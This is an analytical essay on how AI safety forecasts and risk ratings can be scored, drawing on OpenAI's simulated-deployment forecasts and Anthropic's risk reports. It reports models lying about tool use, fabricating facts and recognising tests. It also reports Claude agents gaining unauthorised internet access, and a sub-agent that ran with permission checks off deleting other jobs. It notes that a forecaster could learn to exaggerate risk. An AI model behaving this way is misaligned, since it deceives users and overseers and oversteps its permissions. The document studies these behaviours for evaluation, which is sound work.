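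The researchers measured outcomes in about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026. They also used about 200,000 conversations from each of three earlier models, mainly to test the method retrospectively. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from the API and from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The forecasts therefore provide little information about those uses.

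A model rarely recognises a test that replays real conversations, which is an advantage over written test questions. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real use and evaluations, it labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the replayed ones as evaluations. It correctly labelled at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, forecasts based on traditional evaluations would be too optimistic.

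### The registration and its corrections

The researchers publicly registered their first forecasts on 6 March, which they say was before the release. However, they define their measurement window as opening seven days after deployment, and it opened on 12 March, which implies a release on 5 March. The exact day matters little, because nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April.

On 20 April, the researchers replaced the forecasts with new ones from a more realistic version of the simulation. They kept the same categories, measurement window, score and statistical tests. They made the new forecasts without knowing the outcomes, but more than six weeks after the model's release, so these forecasts could not have informed the decision to release it.

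After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the reference forecasts, both of which had made the simulation look better than it was. One was a programming error in the estimates from hard prompts. The other was a copying error in GPT-5.2's rate of "fabricated facts" (presenting something as true when the chain of thought indicates otherwise), which was registered as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7.

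| Forecasts | Wins against GPT-5.2's rates | p-value | Wins against hard prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| 20 April, references corrected | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The copying error affects one number out of twenty, but it alone explains why the average changes from favouring the simulation to favouring GPT-5.2's rates. In the fabricated-facts category, the simulation wins by a wide margin when the reference is 74 and loses by nearly as much when it is 267.7.

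### Results against the two references

The first and primary reference was the rate at which GPT-5.2 had shown each behaviour in real use. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The table shows nine of the categories, with rates per 100,000 replies. The last column is the simulation's penalty minus the reference's, in nats per 100,000 replies, so a positive number means the simulation did worse.

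| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +99.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
| Conceals uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | +13.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | +7.6 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | −0.8 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | −1.4 |
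| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | −6.0 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | −10.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
| Sum of all 20 categories | | | | +64.6 |

The simulation's best result was for lying about tools, where the rate more than tripled between the two models and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. Its worst result was for fabricated facts, where it forecast less than half the observed rate. The largest error as a ratio was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and the researchers concede that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method.

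The second reference came from OpenAI's usual tests with "challenging prompts", which are real conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave. For each of the nine categories of disallowed content these tests cover, the researchers fitted a line relating the logarithm of the test result to the logarithm of the real rate across three earlier models, then used it to predict the rate for GPT-5.4. The simulation's predictions were more accurate in six of the nine categories and on average, with a p-value of 0.047. The researchers don't treat this result as confirmatory, because they corrected the reference after seeing the outcomes.

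Hard prompts were also a weak baseline. Their forecasts came from a line through three points, which makes a bad fit hard to detect. For example, GPT-5.4 passed every test for non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4. Over the same nine categories, repeating GPT-5.2's rates would have beaten the hard prompts by almost as much as the simulation did. The simulation's total lead was 54.9 nats per 100,000 replies over the hard prompts and 2.8 over GPT-5.2's rates.

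The researchers also pooled three releases to check whether the forecasts got the direction of change right. Among the 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 and the hard prompts in 7. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were in extremism, where every model scored perfectly on them, so they predicted no change. Only four of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4, all of which the simulation got right, and the other nine were retrospective. Among the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right in 8 and the hard prompts in 9, so neither did much better than chance.

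The paper emphasises the large changes because they matter most for a release decision. But nobody could have known beforehand which categories would change the most. Picking them afterwards means selecting on outcomes, which Lerch and colleagues warned against, and it disadvantages a reference that always predicts no change. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 GPT-5.4 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in 3 of the other 9.

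Grouping the categories by forecast avoids this problem. In eight categories, the simulation's forecast differed from GPT-5.2's rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them, and in four the forecast was closer to the actual rate than GPT-5.2's rate was. For someone deciding on a release, a predicted large change was therefore much less reliable than the figure of 12 out of 13 suggests.

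### What the scores reward

For the registered tests, the researchers used the log score, averaged over replies. It is strictly consistent for a rate, so the difficulty comes only from averaging over categories. If a small share θ of the replies shows a behaviour, forecasting c times that rate adds a penalty of about

θ (c − 1 − ln c)

Because of the factor θ, the same relative error adds more to the log loss in a common category. A forecast of half the observed rate adds 62 nats per 100,000 replies for fabricated facts and 0.9 for extremism, because fabricated facts are 70 times as common.

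As a result, three of the 20 categories account for 81% of the total size of the score differences: fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking. The first two contribute so much mainly because they are common, and calculator hacking because the forecast missed by so much. The 11 categories of disallowed content together account for 7%. Leaving out only fabricated facts would have given the simulation the better average.

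This also left the statistical test with little power. The researchers calculated the p-value by giving the 20 differences every possible combination of plus and minus signs and counting how often the average favoured the simulation at least as much as the actual average did. With differences of these sizes, the p-value could fall below 0.05 only if the simulation did better in all three of the largest categories. If it had done worse on calculator hacking and better on the other 19, the p-value would still have been about 0.125.

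An evaluator can change the weights and keep the score valid if the weights are fixed beforehand. Dividing each category's difference by GPT-5.2's rate gives rare categories more weight. The old rates still score better, but now only because of calculator hacking. Dividing by the rate observed for GPT-5.4 would not be valid, because weights that depend on the outcome change which forecast is best to report. Weighting by severity would make more sense than either method. The unweighted average gives a needless request for confirmation the same weight as sexual content involving a minor.

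The log score also penalises overstatement more than understatement by the same factor. A forecast 21 times too low adds about 2.1θ to the expected penalty, while one 21 times too high adds about 17θ. Forecasting the true rate still gives the best expected score, but between two wrong forecasts the score tends to favour the lower one, which is the opposite of what a safety regulator would usually want.

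For most of their descriptive results, the researchers used a simpler measure, the multiplicative error. It is the larger of forecast/outcome and outcome/forecast, so a forecast of 15 for an outcome of 10 gives 1.5, as does a forecast of 10 for an outcome of 15. The measure ignores how common a behaviour is, so the forecast for extremism, which was off by a factor of 3.5 (about 3 replies in 100,000), counts as a worse miss than the forecast for fabricated facts, which was off by a factor of 2.5 (195 replies in 100,000).

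The average multiplicative error also doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low. In the GPT-5.4 study, the nine largest errors were all underestimates.

When incidents are very rare, a wrong forecast can have a lower expected multiplicative error than the true rate, because the researchers add half an incident to each count to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose the true rate is 0.1 per 100,000 and the evaluator checks 100,000 replies. Most such samples contain no incidents and so count as 0.5. A forecast of 0.5 per 100,000 therefore has the lowest expected error, although it is five times the true rate. This distortion is negligible when a category has hundreds of incidents.

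OpenAI reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5 across its forecasts. For GPT-5.4, repeating GPT-5.2's rates gives roughly the same median error. The average errors are 2.6 for the simulation and 2.0 for GPT-5.2's rates, and calculator hacking accounts for the difference. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of forecast and observed rates, over 60 pairs from three releases. A high correlation is easy to get here because some behaviours are a hundred times more common than others in every model. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates.

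### Errors from the simulation and from changed traffic

A forecast can miss because the simulation doesn't reproduce ChatGPT faithfully, or because users of the new model write different things from users of the old one. To separate these errors, the researchers ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to its own users' messages. Inaccuracies in the simulation account for the gap between this simulation's rates and GPT-5.4's real rates, while its gap from the original forecast comes from the change in conversations.

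Most of the error in the largest misses came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the simulation must have contributed at least a factor of eight. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT, which they say they have since fixed. The simulation error and the remaining error can also partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation was faithful.

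A developer can measure part of the simulation error before a release by simulating the old model on its own traffic and comparing the result with its real rates. If the error is the same for the old and new models, it cancels in the ratio between their simulated rates. For harassment, the simulated rate fell 3%, from 37.6 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Reducing GPT-5.2's real rate of 56 by 3% gives a forecast of about 54, much closer to the observed 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. The correction doesn't always help. For non-violent wrongdoing, the observed rate was 11.4, and the correction would have changed the forecast from 12.0 to about 8.

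Changes in traffic were smaller in this study, but they are harder to fix. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of that. The researchers conclude that they should probably have sampled only the most recent conversations. Even recent conversations can't show how people will use an ability that the old model didn't have.

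Coding agents are harder to simulate because what an agent does next depends on files, networks and earlier commands. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage that the forecast is about, so the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. This simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only connections to outside services. The researchers tested it on about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees using Codex. A judge model saw a real and a simulated session side by side. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had them. Random guessing would give 50%.

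A convincing simulation can still differ from real use in important ways. GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested for alignment in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. According to a commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the simulated rate is lower because failing tools make a model suspicious, and a simulation without imitated tools reproduces those failures less often.

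### Behaviours too rare to forecast

The third registered hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur at a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 replies or more. The researchers derived this threshold by assuming that the audit would detect any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new kinds. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 replies would contain 20 cases of a given kind on average, and the chance of fewer than ten is 0.5%. With ten kinds, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%.

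The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new types of misbehaviour, as predicted. The strength of this evidence depends on the assumption that the audit always catches a behaviour that occurs ten times. That assumption rests on one retrospective success, in which the audit found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. Calculator hacking was fairly common, and nobody knows how many other behaviours the audit would miss.

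Behaviour just below the threshold would still occur almost 29,000 times in a billion replies. For known behaviours, OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure rates below 1 in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. The researchers suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for it, much as Angell and colleagues did with importance sampling. This would not help if the failure depended on a new ability that no old conversation calls for.

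### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. The researchers had three GPT-5-series models write new replies in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts of misbehaviour rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time.

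Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended this to five models and 19 categories. They found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, and that the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.65. This is accurate enough to distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 100 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but would be too imprecise to detect most differences between models.

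The conversations are short as well as old. About two thirds have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. Accordingly, the predictions were worst for the six categories most closely tied to tool use, such as lying about tools and calculator hacking. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large in these categories as in the others. They probably averaged differently for this comparison, because it doesn't fit their mean error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories.

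Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. Without it, that mean error rose from 3.6 to 4.0, and predictions of concealed uncertainty got about three times worse. This loss of accuracy seems tolerable for a rough audit. An outside evaluator could therefore produce a reference forecast for a developer to beat, at least for ordinary chat, but would still need the developer to measure the outcomes.

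### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on safety tests, with each major model. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) contains the first forecasts for GPT-5.4, which give the expected share of harmless replies for 11 categories of disallowed content. The forecast for harassment was 99.9534%, or about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. OpenAI expected the real violation rates to be lower than forecast because the simulation left out ChatGPT's other safeguards.

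Ten of the 11 published forecasts were lower than the outcomes in the later paper. The forecast for sexual content was 47 per 100,000 and the outcome was 110. For encouraging emotional reliance, the forecast was 10 and the outcome was 32. Changes in measurement may explain some of the gap, since the rates for GPT-5.2 also differ between the card and the paper. Its rate for sexual content is 59.5 in the card and 88.7 in the paper.

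OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) came out on 23 April, two days after the team first saw the GPT-5.4 outcomes. It forecast about 56 harassing replies per 100,000 and warned that the method was still experimental and sometimes significantly biased. OpenAI never scored these forecasts. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the pipeline had changed too much by July to compare GPT-5.5's real rates with the earlier estimates. OpenAI promised to prioritise checking forecasts against real rates in future cards.

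The July card forecast a harassment rate of 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models. That was less than a sixth of the April forecast for GPT-5.5, yet the July card also predicted that the two models would produce about the same amount of disallowed content on average. Most of the drop in harassment is therefore probably due to a change in measurement. Changing how real use is measured makes an old forecast harder to score, whereas improving the simulation does not. OpenAI could avoid the problem by keeping each set of graders and running it once more on a sample of the new model's traffic.

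The July card reports how closely the new pipeline reproduces GPT-5.5's known rates, but it does not score past forecasts. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures measure only simulation error, not error from changes in traffic. The card also names four categories with statistically significant predicted changes, including a 40% rise in sexual content. OpenAI used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories. If it tested 20 categories and none had changed, one or two would probably still appear significant.

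For coding agents, OpenAI predicted in the same card that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring inside the company then showed increases similar in size to those predicted, although the card gives no figures for the comparison. The test was not fully held out, because some replayed sessions came from employees already using a near-final version of the model.

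OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) forecasts that the model will receive about 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks within OpenAI. Its chapter on disallowed content goes back to testing on hard prompts, and doesn't forecast rates in ChatGPT or report how the July forecasts turned out.

### Graded behaviour and harm

The outcomes in all these comparisons are verdicts by a grading model. The same grader produced the forecasts, so a mistake it makes equally often in both doesn't show up as a forecasting error. The grader matters most for fabricated facts, the category with the largest effect on the registered result. In April, OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations causes false alarms in this category, and in July it described its grader as less precise.

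The violent wrongdoing category counts replies that comply with requests about violent harm or related crimes. The simulation forecast 15.9 such replies per 100,000 and the real rate was also 15.9, the most accurate forecast in the study. But even a perfect grader would measure only what the model wrote, not whether users who got those replies went on to hurt someone.

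## Estimates that no outcome can score

The probability of an event is elicitable, but scoring an estimate of it also requires a stated number and an observed outcome. Many AI risk estimates lack one or the other, and no scoring function can make up for that.

### Verbal ratings

Anthropic rates catastrophic risks in words. The summary of its February 2026 *Risk Report* covers four threats and gives no probability or time period for any of them.

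| Threat | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI models sabotaging the organisations that use them | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic's rating of sabotage, a threat it later renamed misalignment in high-stakes settings, went through several versions in six months. In April, after developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had described alignment risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in a later section. The company settled on "very low", then raised the rating to "low" in August.

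No outcome could have shown whether "very low" or "low" was the mistake in the system card. If no catastrophe follows, both ratings look right. A catastrophe wouldn't refute either one, since unlikely events sometimes happen. An evaluator could score the ratings by assigning them probabilities, such as 1 in 10,000 a year for "very low" and 1 in 100 for "low". But another evaluator could choose 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20, so the scores would depend on how each evaluator read the words.

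Longer definitions don't help if they use more undefined words. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic explained "very low but not negligible" by writing that its models "do not pose a significant risk" of actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes. Readers still have to guess how low the risk is, because "significant" is also undefined.

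In August, Anthropic came closer to a numerical meaning. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through its argument claim by claim. Anthropic defines misalignment risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that remains after safeguards. It splits most of this total into three kinds of misalignment, and treats each as a product:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm not prevented

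This is an expected loss, but it can't be calculated because Anthropic describes the three factors with phrases such as "very unlikely", "low" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" instead of numbers. If "very unlikely" could mean either 1% or 0.01%, that alone makes the product uncertain by a factor of 100. Thezvi accepts the formula as an accounting identity but doesn't see how to calculate the total or what to do with it.

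Some of the evidence behind the August rating was easy to count. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, the main reason for the change was a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, which had internet access and their usual safeguards turned off. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets on the internet. Anthropic could have forecast that number beforehand, and anyone could then have scored the forecast.

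The argument for describing a risk in words instead of numbers is that a number can suggest knowledge that nobody has. Anthropic says in the February report that it struggles to estimate the real danger from biological weapons from test results because it doesn't know how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree about how much hands-on knowledge matters, and its tests have to use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. A figure such as 0.3% would convey none of this, and people would repeat it without the caveats.

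In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that developers should publish a numerical risk estimate, even if it is a guess, and update it as they learn more. They note that NASA often publishes both its estimated chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would halt. None of the five company policies they reviewed, dated 2023 to 2025, made any provision for probabilities. They expect critics to attack any published figure, and see that criticism as part of the reason to publish.

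Their argument seems stronger, because a developer that worries about false precision can give a wide range, such as 0.01% to 1%. Anthropic concluded in February that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test". A company can't weigh a risk against benefits without some idea of how large the risk is, and a rough number would let others check how it weighed them.

Numbers can also help readers see why an estimate changed. According to thezvi, Anthropic's argument still pointed to "very low" in August, but the company chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. Suppose the argument implies a risk of 0.1%, but has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case the risk is 5%. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%, almost six times the figure from the argument alone. A reader who sees only the word "low" can't tell whether the danger grew or the company lost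 confidence in its reasoning.

A developer that prefers to rate risk in words can make its ratings scorable by publishing the probability range each word stands for. Suppose "very low" means a probability below 0.1% a year, "low" means 0.1% to 1%, and "moderate" means anything higher. For each of the two boundaries, the evaluator gives a rating above the boundary a penalty equal to the boundary probability every year, and gives a rating below it a penalty of 1 if the event happens. The table shows the penalties when the true probability is 0.5%.

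| Rating | Penalty without the event | Penalty with the event | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0 | 2 | 0.010 |
| Low | 0.001 | 1.001 | 0.006 |
| Moderate | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

"Low" has the lowest expected penalty, as it should, though the evaluator would still need a defined event and a very long record.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what would have happened without it. Developers use it to argue that releasing a model changes little. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the company's own systems pose relatively lower risks, given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose.

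Suppose two forecasters agree that a certain kind of attack has a 1.2% chance of happening next year if a developer releases its model. One thinks the chance would be 1.0% without the release, so the marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points. The other thinks it would be 0.2%, so the marginal risk is 1.0 percentage points. If the developer releases the model, every scoring function gives both forecasters the same penalty, however many years of data come in, because they gave the same probability of an attack after a release.

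No outcome can score an estimate of marginal risk, because marginal risk depends on two distributions, one for the world with the model and one for the world without it, and nobody observes outcomes from the second. This problem is more basic than a lack of elicitability. Even a thorough investigation of an attack may show only that the attackers used the model, not whether they would have succeeded without it.

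The size of a marginal risk also depends on the baseline, meaning the world without the model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently specify which one they use. It also warns that under a post-AI baseline, every new model can look acceptable while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

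Anthropic's trials of AI help with biological weapons show how this can happen. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon. All of them had the internet. Some also had a version of Claude without safeguards, while a control group had none of Anthropic's models. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The middle column of the table gives the published ratios of the scores with Claude to the control group's score. The last column divides each ratio by the one above it, which assumes that the trials are comparable.

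| Model | Ratio to the control group | Ratio to the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.53 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.53 | 1.49 |

Anthropic's threshold for stronger safeguards was a ratio of 2.8 to the control group. If a later model improved on Opus 4 by 11%, the same step as from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4, it would look like a minor update but would cross the threshold, at 2.81.

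Anthropic uses several baselines. In the February report, it defines marginal risk relative to other developers' systems. In the trial, the baseline is people without Anthropic's models. The scaling policy's threshold for novel weapons depends on what a team could do with help from a model, and in a footnote Anthropic suggests comparing this with a world that has only the best models of 2023.

The policy also requires Anthropic to assess absolute risk, the total that remains after safeguards, and to acknowledge when that total is significant even if the company's own contribution is small. In February, the company described its marginal risk in the same words as the risk if all developers had models and practices like its own. The two risks could differ a lot. If five similar developers each added 0.1 percentage points to the risk, the total would be about 0.5 points.

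A randomized trial is the best way to approximate, on a small scale, what would have happened without the model. If participants are randomly assigned to work with or without the model, the control group's average score estimates what the other participants would have scored without it. A forecaster can then predict the ratio between the two groups' average scores, and an evaluator can score that prediction against the result.

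Such trials are small, so their results are imprecise. Participants using Opus 4 scored an average of 63%, give or take 13 points, against 25% for the control group. That margin alone means the ratio between the two scores could be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0, so it may fall above or below the threshold. Every participant's plan also contained critical failures, so the scores measure how much the model improved flawed plans, not how many attacks it would cause.

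No one can run a trial that compares a whole society with and without an AI model. A developer could publish estimates of societal harm for both cases, but an evaluator could score only the estimates for the case that occurs. The estimated difference between the two cases would still rest on the developer's reasoning.

### Forecasts that change the decision

A risk estimate may lead people to prevent the harm. Ai.rud.is reported that Anthropic's tests before release showed a large advance in Mythos 5's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The company limited the model to invited users and gave the public Fable 5, which has the same weights but broader filters against misuse. Nobody will observe how much damage a general release of Mythos 5 would have done. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities.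 Any forecast that assumed the original schedule can't be scored either.

In some cases, no forecast can be correct. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a serious incident, and the developer will add safeguards that cut this to 1% if the published forecast is 5% or more. Any forecast of at least 5% makes the true probability 1%, while any lower forecast leaves it at 10%, so no forecast can match the true probability. A forecast of exactly 5%, the lowest that triggers the safeguards, nevertheless has the best expected Brier score. Its expected penalty is 0.0115, compared with 0.0180 for a forecast of 10% and 0.0981 for a forecast of 1%.

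The forecaster can avoid the contradiction by giving two conditional forecasts, 10% without the safeguards and 1% with them. Both can be true, but an evaluator can score only one.

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes regulating AI companies with forecasts of this kind. AI models of different origins would read each company's code, training runs and research notes, then forecast the probability of specific disasters within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company carried on as planned. A high enough probability would trigger a pause, which would end once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

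Abaluck wants these forecasts to be as precise as prediction-market contracts. Abaluck's example is the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people by 1 June 2029 if OpenAI deploys a model called GPT-7 before 1 June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The event and period are clear, but access to GPT-7 must also have been a necessary or substantial cause, which again raises the difficulty of marginal risk.

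If the forecast is high and the regulator stops the release, nobody can score the forecast because the release it was conditional on never happens. The record of scored forecasts then contains only those low enough to permit a release, so it can't show whether forecasts of 30%, which would halt a company's work, are accurate. The rule for ending a pause has the same weakness because it relies on forecasts about resuming, which nobody can score during the pause.

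Forecasters may also steer the decision towards the option that is easier to predict. Suppose the regulator allows a release if the forecast chance of an incident is at most 5%. The true chance is 4% with a release and 0.5% with a pause, and the regulator scores only the forecast for the option it chooses.

| Forecast for a release | Decision | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (true) | Release | 0.0384 |
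| 6% | Pause | 0.0050 |

Exaggerating the risk cuts the forecaster's expected penalty by almost 90%. An AI forecaster trained to minimise its penalty could learn to exaggerate even if nobody intended it to.

The general remedy is to let chance play some part in the decision. Let a and b be the reported probabilities of an incident with a release and with a pause, and let π be the probability that the regulator chooses the release, given the reports. The regulator scores the forecast for the chosen option and divides the penalty by the probability of having chosen it. The expected penalty is then

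π × E S(a, Y_release)/π + (1 − π) × E S(b, Y_pause)/(1 − π) = E S(a, Y_release) + E S(b, Y_pause)

Because π cancels out, the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the decision and does best by reporting truthfully for both options. In the example, truthful forecasts have an expected penalty of 0.0434, and exaggerating to 6% raises it to 0.0438. The cancellation requires π to be strictly between 0 and 1. If the regulator never releases a model with a forecast above 5%, a release forecast above 5% is never scored, and weighting cannot correct for that.

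This requirement is unacceptable for catastrophic risks, because the regulator would occasionally have to release a model that the forecasters consider too dangerous. Making such releases rare would make the scores extremely noisy, because a release with a 1% chance of being chosen would have its penalty multiplied by 100.

The regulator could avoid the lottery by giving every pause a fixed penalty and leaving the forecast for the pause unscored. In the example, the penalty would be 0.0475, which is 0.05 × 0.95. The forecaster then does best with a release if the true risk is below 5% and with a pause if it is above. But every forecast above 5% receives the same penalty, so the forecaster has no incentive to distinguish 6% from 60%. Abaluck's proposal depends on that distinction, because the pause is supposed to end when the forecast falls.

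Abaluck would validate the forecasters on more frequent events, such as release dates, benchmark results of unreleased models and security incidents short of disaster. His analysis of the ForecastBench forecasting tests suggests that, by June 2026, the best language models were about as accurate as the median member of the public but less accurate than proven expert forecasters. Such tests can measure a forecaster's skill, but not its honesty when the forecast determines what happens. A regulator could check that honesty by randomising low-stakes decisions, such as which of two acceptable monitoring systems a model gets for a month.

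Unless decisions are randomised, a conditional forecast can also differ from the effect of a decision. Suppose a company's secret tests have a 90% chance of going well, in which case releasing the model carries a 1% risk, and a 10% chance of going badly, in which case it carries a 30% risk. If the company releases the model only when the tests go well, "the risk if the company releases the model" is 1%. But the risk if someone released it regardless of the tests would be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. Abaluck acknowledges that a regulator would ideally want forecasts of how each possible intervention changes the risk, but he settles for conditional forecasts because forecasts of an intervention's effect would depend heavily on its details. He thinks conditional forecasts can show that some action is needed, though not which one.

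### Unrecorded and misrecorded outcomes

An evaluator scores forecasts against a record of what happened, and the record may be wrong. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 100,000 messages. A monitor detects 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless messages. The recorded rate per 100,000 messages is

0.9 × 1 + 10 = 10.9

The true rate is 1, but a forecast of 10.9 scores best. Under the log score, the likelihood ratio favoring the wrong forecast reaches 20 after about 19,000 messages, and collecting more messages makes the evaluator more certain of the wrong answer. Even if the model misbehaved twice as often, the recorded rate would rise by only 8%, to 11.8.

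If both error rates are known, the evaluator can correct the record:

true rate = (recorded rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

With the figures above, the formula gives a true rate of 1 per 100,000. If the false alarm rate is really 9 per 100,000 instead of 10, the result rises to 2.1, and if it is 11, the result is negative. For rare behaviour, having people check the flagged messages is more reliable. A million messages would produce about 109 flags, of which 9 would be real. The evaluator could then estimate the detection rate by planting known cases and counting how many the monitor catches.

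Real records can have worse gaps than this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, after a misconfigured test environment let them onto the internet. Thezvi adds that the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic noticed only in a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. The review changed the recorded rate from zero to about 1 in 47,000, so a forecast of zero would have gone from a perfect log score to an infinite penalty.

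The three incidents occurred in a part of Anthropic's traffic where the company monitored only 0.2% of activity, according to ai.rud.is. If each incident counts as one item, a random sample of 0.2% has a 0.6% chance of including at least one of them. Random sampling at a known rate doesn't bias an estimate, because the evaluator can multiply the count by 500. But most short records will contain no incidents.

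Gaps that aren't random distort a score more. In another case from the August report, an employee whose AI use Anthropic didn't log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started sub-agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff found out because of the deletion, so an equally unauthorised but harmless action would probably have gone unrecorded. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no log to confirm this, so an evaluator couldn't tell whether to count the case as misbehaviour or an honest mistake.

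Anthropic has published at least one forecast that could be scored against an outcome. It expected that effective, publicly known jailbreaks that work on any dangerous request would be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less". In February 2026, the company checked this forecast and reported that it knew of no such jailbreak in more than six months. The words "or less" make the forecast an upper bound, so a result of zero is consistent with it but doesn't show that it was a good estimate.

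The check also shows how hard it is to know what happened. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that it would treat a period when its filters were down and harmful queries got answers as somewhat like a period with a jailbreak available, only worse. When it published this, the filters for biological weapons had already been off for months in one part of its traffic. According to ai.rud.is, they blocked nothing from May 2025 to April 2026 for roughly 50,000 people who rated answers for outside vendors, across about 133 million exchanges. Whether those months count against the forecast depends on whether any harmful query got an answer. The filters' logs should have settled this, but the setting that disabled the filters also stopped them from logging what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had, flagged 62 that were not part of authorised testing, and found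 no evidence of concerning misuse.

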